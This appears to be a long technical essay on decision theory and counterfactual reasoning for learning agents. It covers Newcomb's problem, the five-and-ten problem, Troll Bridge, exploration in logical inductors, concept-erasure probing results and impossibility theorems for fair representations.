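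Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), treats a choice as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. The agent asks which output would have the best results, and lets everything that depends on that output vary with it. If the predictor made its forecast by modelling the agent's computation, the contents of the box depend on the output, and the agent should take one box. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer for a different reason. Under functional decision theory, the agent holds fixed any fact that is correlated with the output but doesn't depend on it, such as a fact linked to the output only through a gene.

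The running example, in which the hidden condition C makes the better action look worse, separates the three theories.

| Theory | What may vary with the act | Newcomb's problem | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Everything the act is evidence for | One box | Action 0 (−2 against −7) |
| Causal | What the act causes | Both boxes | Action 1 (−4 against −5) |
| Functional | What depends on the output of the agent's computation | One box | Action 1 (−4 against −5) |

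The evidential answer to the running example changes if the agent can observe the inclination through which C affects its choice, as in the tickle defence. The functional answer assumes that C influences the choice but does not depend on the agent's computation.

Kment defends a mixed view because of a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. Let P be the proposition that the past and the laws determined that the agent would not raise its arm. Raising the arm wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false. Not raising it wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false. The agent can't influence P, and raising the arm pays $9 more in either case, so the standard causal theory recommends it. But an agent that raises its arm is certain to lose $1, and one that doesn't is certain to win $1.

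According to Kment, the agent should hold fixed the facts its decision doesn't affect, but should evaluate each option assuming that the option is compatible with those facts. This amounts to using the evidential rule if those facts determine the act, and the causal rule if they don't. An agent that is unsure averages the two evaluations, weighted by how likely it thinks each case is. The bet is a problem for any agent that knows it is deterministic, since such an agent could not act differently with its entire past held fixed.

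### "C matches A" in the running example

The running example has its own counterpart to "the predictor is right". Let M be true when C matches the action, which means that C is present with action 1 or absent with action 0. M is true in 80% of the cases with either action, so it is independent of the action. Together with the action it also determines the utility:

| | M true (0.8) | M false (0.2) | Average |
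|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −9 | 1 | −7 |
| Action 0 | 0 | −10 | −2 |

An estimator that holds M fixed gets the conditional values right, as with every action-independent Z, but it gets individual cases wrong. For example, after action 1 has brought −9, the counterfactual value of action 0 is −10. The estimator gives 0 instead, because changing the action while holding M fixed turns C off.

The other lists that satisfy the lemma are no better on average. In any of them, the entry for action 1 is −9 in 80% of cases and 1 in the other 20%, and the entry for action 0 is 0 in 80% of cases and −10 in the other 20%. The true lists pair −9 with −10 when C is present and 1 with 0 when it is absent, and each pair occurs in half the cases. These frequencies do not satisfy the lemma because the true lists are correlated with the action, so requiring independence excludes the true lists when there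 is a confounder like C. An independent list can pair the outcomes correctly in at most 40% of cases.

If the agent chose its action by tossing a coin, the true lists would be among the candidates, and every candidate would give the correct averages of −4 and −5. But the data would fit equally well if −9 were paired with 0, and 1 with −10, so randomising the action would not determine the counterfactual values.

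An encoder that runs before the agent acts can't compute M, because M depends on the action. The danger is greatest for summaries that an encoder computes after the action, when its input can include the action and its results.

### The faithfulness assumption

Counterfactual credit assignment, which trains a hindsight statistic Φ to be independent of the action A given the situation X, needs an extra assumption to exclude variables like M. Mesnard and colleagues assume that the causal model is faithful. This means that variables are independent only when the causal diagram requires it, and never because several influences happen to cancel out. Their proof that the method estimates counterfactual values then has three steps:

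1. Φ is independent of the action, so by faithfulness no causal path leads from the action to Φ.
2. Φ therefore depends only on the situation and on background noise that the action doesn't affect.
3. Once X and Φ are known, the action provides no further information about that noise. The average utility recorded for an action is then the average it would have brought in all the cases with the same X and Φ.

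M violates faithfulness because it is statistically independent of the action even though it changes with it. The conclusion also fails. When M is true, the recorded average for action 0 is 0, but C is present in half of those cases, so forcing the agent to take action 0 in all of them would give an average of −5.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Suppose that the agent tosses a coin to choose its action, and C is present in 60% of cases instead of 50%. M is then true in 60% of the cases with action 1 and 40% of those with action 0, so it is no longer independent of the action. This defence is weaker for trained representations. Training with an independence penalty pushes the encoder towards such cancellations, and the lemma guarantees that they exist if the encoder has access to the action and the outcome.

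The other part of the training objective, which rewards Φ for predicting utility, sometimes helps. In the coin-toss variant of the running example, a baseline that uses M is no better than the ordinary one, but one that uses C removes almost all of the error, so training favours C. In the guessing game, the same objective favours the wrong variable if the guess really affects the result. How the coin landed doesn't help predict a win unless the guess is also known, so it leaves a mean squared error of 0.25. The win itself is independent of the guess and leaves no error. An agent that uses the win as Φ attributes every result to luck. Its policy doesn't suffer, because both guesses are equally good, but its counterfactual estimates are wrong in every game.

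### What learning agents converge to

Reinforcement-learning agents don't explicitly choose a decision theory, but their learning rules have consequences similar to choosing one. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions, called Newcomblike decision processes. In one example, an experiment randomly alternates a self-driving car between careful and aggressive days. It might show that careful driving is better, because other drivers wouldn't know which kind of day it was. But if people learn that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often. The experiment correctly measures the effects of a careful act but misses this effect of a careful policy.

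In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to p, the probability with which the agent takes one box. The opaque box contains 10 units with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box contains 5. The average rewards are

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy, with an average payoff of 10. But many learning algorithms, including Q-learning, estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. At every p, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, so such an agent moves towards taking both boxes and ends up with 5.

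Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose an agent's estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions it rates highest. If its policy converges, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning every action the agent takes under it is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in their Newcomb's problem. The result requires the agent to keep exploring. Otherwise, it could settle on taking one box because it had stopped testing the alternative.

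This doesn't show that learning agents follow causal decision theory in general. In the version with a fixed accuracy of 99%, the predictor responds to the action itself, and Bell and colleagues point out that this makes the problem an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. An agent that averages its rewards would find that taking one box yields $990,000 and taking both yields $11,000, so it would take one box. The difference comes from the statistics of the agent's experience. When the predictor knows only the policy, the agent's random draw is independent of the contents of the box, so the conditional and interventional values agree for any fixed policy, but they differ when the predictor foresees the draw.

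The agent's choice also depends on what it assigns values to. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners evaluate whole policies instead of actions. Such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In the example above, they would compare 5 + 5p for different values of p and settle on one box.

Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict his policy, waits in the city the traveller is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that always takes its highest-rated action, apart from occasional exploration, can't adopt that policy, so it never converges. In simulations of a similar game, agents that chose each action with probability proportional to a smooth function of its estimated value often converged if they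 reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which agents of this kind can't converge to any policy.

### The same gap in fairness research

In fairness research, demographic parity differs from counterfactual fairness in the same way. Demographic parity compares predictions across groups, whereas counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction for a person would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) refutes a published claim that the two are equivalent.

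In his counterexample, people in each of two groups have normally distributed scores, and the predictor reports how many standard deviations a person is above their own group's average. The reports have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the score a person would have in one group and the score they would have in the other. Someone two standard deviations above average in one group would be, in expectation, 2ρ standard deviations above average in the other. The report stays the same if ρ is 1, but if ρ is 0, a person's standing in one group provides no information about their standing in the other.

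Nobody can observe both scores for one person, so no data can reveal ρ, even from an experiment that assigns the attribute at random. The two conditions can coincide under strong assumptions, for example if a score is the sum of a group effect and a personal term that would be the same in either group. Silva advises looking for the causal assumption behind any claim that a purely statistical test guarantees a counterfactual result. One way to achieve parity is for the attribute's direct influence on the prediction to cancel its influence through the score, which he compares to an unfaithful distribution.

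Counterfactual fairness doesn't guarantee demographic parity either, and the running example shows how each condition can hold without the other. C is correlated with the action but stays the same when the action changes, while M is uncorrelated with the action but reverses when it changes. A penalty on the mutual information between Z and the action therefore pushes the encoder to remove C but not M.

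## What happens when the agent is nearly certain of what it will do?

If an agent is certain to take one action in a situation, every representation is independent of its action there, because the action never varies. The agent also has no data on what the other actions would lead to. A penalty on information about the action is therefore zero in the situations where the agent knows least about its alternatives.

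### Independence without overlap

A representation Z can't contain more information about the action than there is to learn:

I(Z;A|X=x) ≤ H(A|X=x)

The right-hand side is the entropy of the action in situation x. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action there, so any Z meets the constraint. If the gambler in the earlier example always bets on heads, even a summary that contains the winnings is independent of the bet, so the constraint no longer excludes it.

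A policy can be certain in every situation and still act differently in different ones. The overall information I(Z;A) can then be above zero, and an encoder can reduce it only by removing information about the situation. As a result, for the car that always brakes in two situations and accelerates in two others, the estimate for accelerating in one situation came from a different situation.

The data run out gradually as an agent becomes more certain. In the coin-toss variant of the running example, the agent chooses at random without regard to the hidden condition C. Let p be the probability of action 0, which brings −10 or 0 equally often. A reweighted estimate divides the utility of each case with action 0 by p, counts every other case as zero, and averages over all cases. On average it gives the correct value of −5, and the variance from each case is

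E[U²|do(0)] / p − E[U|do(0)]² = 50/p − 25

A thousand cases give these figures:

| Probability of action 0 | Most information Z can contain about the action | Expected cases with action 0 | Variance per case | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 500 | 75 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 100 | 475 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 10 | 4,975 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | no estimate |

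The actions differ by only one unit, but when p is 0.01, the standard error is more than two units, and a single case with a utility of −10 moves the estimate by one unit. A plain average over the ten or so cases with action 0 has a smaller standard error, about 1.6, but its variance also grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. The blog post *Musings on Exploration* cites a similar theorem for agents that calculate their estimates instead of sampling: conditioning on an event of probability p can multiply the error by 1/p.

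### Estimates that experience never corrects

When p is zero, the conditional value of the action is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this in their self-predicting agents by requiring a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every possible history a positive probability. Including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

This makes the estimate defined but not accurate. Suppose an agent is 99% confident in a hypothesis under which it always takes action 1, and gives 1% to the random hypothesis, under which it takes each action half the time. If it conditions on taking action 0, the probability of the random hypothesis becomes

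(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0) = 1

The value of action 0 then comes entirely from a hypothesis that the agent almost rules out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a robot that is confident that it always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged robot to do badly at everything, so it keeps going left, even if the right path is better.

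Experience doesn't correct the agent's beliefs about actions it never takes. This is sometimes harmless. Meulemans and colleagues describe a result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer about repeated games in which the players see all of each other's moves. In these games, any play that results from such uncorrected beliefs can also result from a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone responds optimally to the others' actual strategies. Kalai and Lehrer later showed that this doesn't hold in general when players see only part of what happens.

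### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can reason about its own program may be certain of its action without any experience. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that chooses wrongly. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

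Two facts about logic make the program unsafe, even though nobody would expect it to find a proof that the five is better. The first is that "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. The second is that, by Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

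1. Suppose there is a proof of S and the agent finds it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can establish this by examining its own code.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

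Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call the more general problem spurious counterfactuals. Every step in the proof is valid, and S is true. The mistake is using S to judge what the agent would get by taking the ten. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, since it needs time to find the proof in the first place.

A different program could search for any proof about the consequences of both actions, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. It would succeed here because the correct proof is very short. But if the payment depended on a complicated calculation with the same result, the correct proof would be longer, and the program could find a short spurious proof first.

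An agent's knowledge that it chooses well can also make a bad option look good. The wiki entry *5-and-10* informally describes an agent that reasons that it always maximises money, so if it chose $5 over $10, the $5 would have to be worth more. In *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a sensible professor imagines slashing his own tyres and infers that he must have had an excellent reason.

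### Why independence doesn't block the proof

The agent in the five-and-ten problem always takes the same action, so that action has no entropy and its mutual information with any representation is already zero, which leaves training with nothing to remove. The proof also relies on the agent's source code, not on correlations in recorded data. An agent that can read its code can therefore work out its choice again after an encoder has erased every forecast of it from the network's activations.

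Adding some uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95%.

Changing the statement that the agent tries to prove does block the proof. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* replaces "if I take the ten" with a statement about a modified program that is identical to the agent except that it always returns ten in this situation. The agent then reasons about a program that takes the ten, so the statement can't be true merely because its "if" part is false. A commenter replies that this is basically the do-operator of causal decision theory, and might fail on other problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. The post describes one such failure. In a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, the agent would defect against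 an opponent that cooperates only when this causes the agent to cooperate.

### Forced exploration

Logical inductors use probabilities in place of proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the results of long computations, and refines those probabilities over time. The algorithm works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on the statements, and the prices are the probabilities.

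The five-and-ten problem reappears in this market. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) imagines a trader that has most of the money. It bets correctly on what happens if the agent takes the five, and it bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the ten. The agent believes the prices and takes the five. This voids the bet about the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same next time. One reader suggested making the market give each action a minimum probability. Another replied that the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the ten.

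Epsilon-exploration has the agent take a random action with a small probability ε. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the ten in nearly every round when it isn't exploring. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

Exploration can be disastrous when mistakes are irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards near the ground and overwriting one's own source code as examples. It recommends exploring only when the agent expects the information to be worth the risk. But such an agent can get stuck if it starts out convinced that any unusual action leads to disaster, so the post suggests that the agent defer to a human early on.

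Others may also respond differently to an exploratory action than to a deliberate one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing it. An agent that has stolen only while exploring might therefore learn that stealing is profitable, even though the interviewer would never hire an agent that steals deliberately.

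Garrabrant shows the same failure in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows no more than the agent. Suppose, for example, that the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that it would take the $5 bill. An agent that almost always takes the $5 bill gets about $105 per round, and one that almost always takes the $10 bill gets about $10. But the predictor can't foresee exploration, so for any given prediction, the agent finds in explored rounds that the $10 bill pays $5 more. It learns to take the $10 bill and loses the larger reward, because exploration correctly measures the effect of an unpredicted action but not the effect of a settled habit, which the predictor can foresee.

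### Troll Bridge

Proof-based agents can use a stricter kind of exploration called the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it takes that action immediately. As long as its logic is consistent, it can then never prove that it will avoid a particular action, so the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem fails.

*Troll Bridge* presents a counterexample due mostly to Sam Eisenstat. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the probabilistic version, this means crossing because of the chicken rule, which applies when the agent gives crossing a probability of zero. The agent reasons as follows:

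1. Suppose I can prove that crossing brings −10, and I cross anyway.
2. Crossing looked worse than staying, so I can only have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10.
4. A proof that crossing brings −10 would thus make it true, so by Löb's theorem I can prove it.

The agent then stays put. It would do so even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing would lead to one. Random exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll punishes that too. According to *Troll Bridge*, a logical-inductor agent that explores can cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

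*Musings on Exploration* considers the problem unfair because the troll punishes randomised trials, the best way to discover causes, and because similar trolls could defeat most standard learning algorithms. But *Troll Bridge* points out that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that starts out optimistic will keep crossing, while the logical agent refuses whatever its initial beliefs. The logical agent may have a long record of safe crossings, so lack of data can't fully explain its refusal.

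*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes that an agent shouldn't calculate its estimates of what each action would bring from its conditional estimates, or the reverse. The two should still agree in real situations, since otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Under this proposal, a hypothetical proof that crossing brings −10 would lower only the conditional estimate. The agent might still cross for a good reason, so step 2 would fail. The post doesn't construct an agent that works this way.

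### Learning from similar agents

A large program can learn from smaller versions of itself that faced the same choice. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argues that this makes exploration work even for decisions an agent faces only once, because simpler agents do most of the exploring. A minority of those agents would make an irreversible mistake. The post's author replies that the standard design still explores infinitely often, so it takes no fewer risks overall.

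Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* builds learning from similar agents into the market. Each trader receives a possible action as an extra input and bets on what the world would be like if the agent took it. Running the market once for each action gives the agent a separate set of beliefs about each option, which it uses to calculate expected utilities. Traders gain or lose money based on their predictions for the actions that earlier agents actually took.

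The design gives a definite answer for every action, but Benson-Tilsen says it probably still suffers from spurious counterfactuals. The scoring rule may be the reason, since a trader that predicts accurately for the actions earlier agents took can make up its predictions for the rest without losing money. If all the earlier agents took the five, nothing in their history would show that a prediction about the ten was false.

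### Stiennon's counterfactuals

Nisan Stiennon tried to combine exploration with information that reveals the agent's choice. An early stage of a logical inductor is still uncertain about what the agent will do, so it can estimate the value of every action. But it lacks facts available at later stages, possibly including the choice itself.

The solution in Stiennon's *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* closely resembles an action-independent representation. It turns the later facts, X, into a variable Z that is independent of the action according to the early beliefs. The early stage then estimates the utility of each action given Z. Among the variables independent of the action, Stiennon chose one that maximised I(Z;X|A), the information Z provides about X when the action is also known.

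Stiennon later added a note that the article has major flaws. Its theorem and examples work only if Z maximises the unconditional information, I(Z;X), and much depends on which facts X includes. The two criteria can differ in the running example if X is C. The misleading variable M, which is true when C matches the action, carries 0.72 bits about C for someone who knows the action, the maximum possible. On its own, M carries no information about C, so the unconditional criterion gives no reason to choose it.

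*An environment for studying counterfactuals* isolates the difficulty with an agent that usually chooses the action it rates highest, but has to explore with a small probability ε. Before acting, the agent sees an observation that can reveal both facts about the world and whether it is about to explore. It has an accurate probability distribution over everything that may happen, including its own actions. Suppose a delivery robot sees "rain, not exploring". If it conditions on this, the routes it won't take have probability zero, so it can't estimate their value. If it ignores the observation, it can estimate the value of every route, but it can't take the rain into account.

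Stiennon's agent infers the hidden state of the world, such as rain, from its observation. It then drops the observation and conditions on the state and each action in turn. The agent explores in some of the rainy cases, so every route has a positive probability among them. The agent depends on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle allows the agent to have accurate beliefs about itself without contradiction.

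Stiennon proved that when this agent isn't exploring, its estimate of the value of the action it takes is off by at most 4√ε times the maximum utility, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If the agent explores once in 10,000 rounds (ε = 0.0001), for example, the error is at most 4% of the maximum in at least 99% of cases. Stiennon also proved that the agent achieves the highest average utility possible given the exploration it has to do.

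The summary in this method is independent of whether the agent is exploring, but not of the action. Rain may be a confounder, because it can affect both the robot's route and its travel time, but the agent keeps it in the summary. Engineers could in principle train an encoder to do the same by making Z independent of a recorded exploration flag, which would be a new use of the fairness methods. Z wouldn't have to discard the facts the policy relies on, as it would if it had to be independent of the action.

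The agent must also choose how to split its observation into a part about exploration and a part about the world. Stiennon calls such a split a thin counterfactual. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* notes that several splits are often possible, and that preferring one as more natural requires a richer concept of counterfactuals, which nobody had formalised for logical uncertainty. Stiennon's agent picks the split with the highest expected utility.

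The proofs require exploration to affect utility only through the action, which rules out Troll Bridge. If the setting were extended to include Troll Bridge, Stiennon expected the agent to be afraid to cross. The proofs also assume the oracle, which no ordinary program can implement. Stiennon left a version for logical inductors to future work.

### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a later theory that does not need estimates for untaken actions. An agent faces a series of decisions and considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward for each decision, and these estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it infinitely often by following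 its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

In a repeated five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis is that the agent should take the ten and will get 10 for doing so. An agent that takes the five and estimates its reward at 5 must test this hypothesis, and it gets 10 every time it does. It therefore can't reject the hypothesis forever, and learns to take the ten in almost every round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for options that guarantee a minimum reward, if the agent can identify those options efficiently.

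Such an agent can be built with an auction. The hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and the winner pays the reward it promised and receives the actual one. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance whose total grows without limit, so it can always eventually afford another test. But the average allowance per round falls to zero, so a hypothesis that keeps promising far too much can afford tests more and more rarely.

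The agent doesn't have to choose its tests at random, so a predictor may be able to foresee them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, where Garrabrant's exploring agent would lose the larger reward. They object to requiring randomisation because its usual purpose is to minimise regret, the shortfall from what other options would have given, and minimising regret can lower the rewards the agent actually gets.

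These guarantees hold only in the long run and only for the immediate reward of each decision. The agent doesn't consider how a choice will affect later decisions, so it has no reason to avoid testing an action that yields a high reward once but does irreversible damage.

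## Does the independence hold after training and after the policy changes?

Training usually leaves some information about the action in a representation, even when measurements taken during training don't detect it. A representation that does become exactly independent of the action is independent only under the policy that produced the data, and it can lose that independence as soon as the agent learns to act differently.

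### What a fresh classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early warning about adversarial training in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the encoder's output. During training, the adversary did no better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output.

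| Task and protected attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the sentiment test, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the attacker's was 56.0%, although both had the same architecture and data. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%. A likely reason the attacker did better is that it trains on a fixed encoder, while the adversary has to keep adjusting to one that changes.

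Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder couldn't learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg also tried unbalanced data, in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group. On that data, the attacker's accuracy was 60.6% with the standard adversary and rose to as much as 69.4% with larger ones. An agent's records are unbalanced in this way whenever its policy responds to facts that also affect utility.

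### Why a failed probe proves little

A classifier that tests for leftover information is called a probe, and its result is only a lower bound. The information Z contains about the action is H(A) − H(A|Z). On new data, a probe's average log loss can't be lower than H(A|Z), so

I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − (the probe's average log loss)

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) uses this bound to estimate what word representations contain. The two sides are equal only if the probe gives the true probability of each action for every Z. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) reports tests in which the estimate rose when a small neural network replaced a linear probe, and rose again with fine-tuning.

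Accuracy has the same limitation. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) shows that the total variation distance between two groups' distributions of Z is one less than twice the best possible balanced accuracy. An attacker with 56% balanced accuracy therefore proves that the distance is at least 0.12, but one with 50% gives no information about the distance, which is always at least zero.

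Probing features one at a time can also miss a leak. Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, prove that two features can each be harmless alone but together allow the greatest possible unfairness. In the coin-toss variant of the running example, the hidden condition C is independent of the action, and so is M, which is true when C matches the action. But together, C and M determine the action.

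An upper limit on I(Z;A) has to come from the encoder. If the encoder adds noise to its output, as in the method of Tang and colleagues, the average KL term in its loss is at least I(Z;X), which is at least I(Z;A). This limit is usually far too high to be useful because it includes all the information Z contains about the situation. Pushing it close to zero would remove almost all of that information.

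### Tests of recent erasure methods

Linear erasure leaves the most information behind. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a test that used LEACE, a linear erasure method, to remove information about whether an image's background was land or water from one layer of a network. Probes were then measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random image with one background above a random image with the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A newly trained linear probe scored 0.59 after the edit, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes worked again, because the network's later layers had turned the remaining nonlinear information back into a linear form. If an engineer erased a forecast of an agent's choice from a single layer, the forecast could return in the same way.

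The largest recent comparison comes from Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*. Their best method, MANCE++, starts with linear erasure. It then repeatedly trains a nonlinear classifier and moves the activations to defeat it, but only in directions in which natural activations vary. They tested 13 language models on three concepts, which makes 39 settings. In each setting they measured how far a fresh nonlinear probe exceeded the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. They also limited how much accuracy the erasure could cost on a related task, such as predicting a person's profession after erasing gender. The figures below are averages in percentage points:

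| Allowed loss on the related task | LEACE | INLP, which removes linear traces repeatedly | Obliviator | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18.3 | 14.1 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 points | 18.6 | 13.7 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 points | 18.6 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The averages slightly overstate how well MANCE++ does, because they leave out settings in which a method exceeded the allowed loss. At one point, MANCE++ stayed within the limit in 33 of the 39 settings and Obliviator in all of them. Avitan and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe measures leakage but doesn't prove there is none. The probe is a small neural network like the ones that guide the erasure, so it could miss leakage that another kind of classifier would find.

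Erasing a concept lowers accuracy on a related task more when the two are correlated. One of the tests used short biographies in which gender and profession are strongly correlated. When MANCE++ was allowed to lower accuracy on profession by one point, it reduced the gender probe's accuracy to chance for only 3 of the 13 models. With five points allowed, it did so for 12.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. When Simai and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek's representations, a classifier predicted profession with 76% accuracy and gender with about 57%. With GPT-2, the accuracies were about 70% and 58%. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator lost little accuracy on DeepSeek when it could use the profession labels. They suggest that the trade-off comes partly from how a model stores the two concepts, not only from a real link between them. A better model would help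 an agent less, because a policy that responds to a fact creates a real link between the fact and the action.

A test on pooled data can miss leaks within parts of it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares methods that leave equally little for an ordinary linear probe to detect, and trains separate probes within each class of the main task. On the biographies, most methods still leaked a lot within classes. Hindsight statistics need a similar test because they must be independent of the action within each situation.

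How much a leak matters depends on what the representation is for. Information about the action that leaks into a hindsight statistic weakens the learning signal, but if the statistic allowed the action to be guessed correctly 56% of the time, the signal in the coin-toss variant would fall only from 0.50 to 0.49. In features available before acting, the leftover information about the action may be the confounder itself, which the value estimator needs.

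### A guarantee that ends when the data change

Even perfect removal applies to only one distribution of data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that only a constant representation can guarantee demographic parity for every distribution.

Suppose a bank's representation shows whether an applicant has savings, and a classifier approves everyone with savings. At some branch, half the applicants might be men with savings and half women without. The classifier would then approve all the men and none of the women. A similar branch is possible for any representation that isn't constant, because some member of one group must have a different Z from some member of the other. The proof puts half the probability on each of these two kinds of people.

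The paper also gives the example of a designer who has data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. The example is slightly misleading because parity compares approval rates within the groups, so a change in group sizes alone doesn't affect it. Parity fails when the mix of people within a group changes.

The failure doesn't require an extreme distribution. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider a classifier whose error rates stay the same while the share of positive cases, s, changes within each group. Its rate of positive predictions in a group is

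s · (true positive rate) + (1 − s) · (false positive rate)

If half the cases in each of two groups are positive, a classifier that outputs "yes" for 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative cases will output "yes" 50% of the time in both groups. If the share of positive cases rises to 70% in one group, the "yes" rate in that group rises to 62%, and the classifier no longer satisfies parity. Asiaee and Aryan prove that an informative classifier can satisfy parity both before and after such a change only if the changes in the two groups' shares have one exact ratio.

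### Two tasks with one representation

Lechner and colleagues prove another limit for equalised odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups among people with the same label. Suppose a representation is meant to serve two tasks on the same population, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will stay in a job for a year, and that the share of positive labels differs between the groups in at least one task. Then the representation can't allow perfect predictions on both tasks while guaranteeing that every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds for both.

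The proof uses each perfect predictor on the other task, where it must also satisfy equalised odds:

1. Divide each group into people who would do both things, only repay, only stay, or neither.
2. If the repayment predictor has equal error rates on the job task, the ratio of "both" to "only stay" is the same in the two groups, and so is the ratio of "only repay" to "neither".
3. If the job predictor has equal error rates on the loan task, the ratios of "both" to "only repay" and of "only stay" to "neither" are also the same.
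4. All four shares must then be the same in the two groups, which contradicts the assumption that one task's positive labels are more common in one group.

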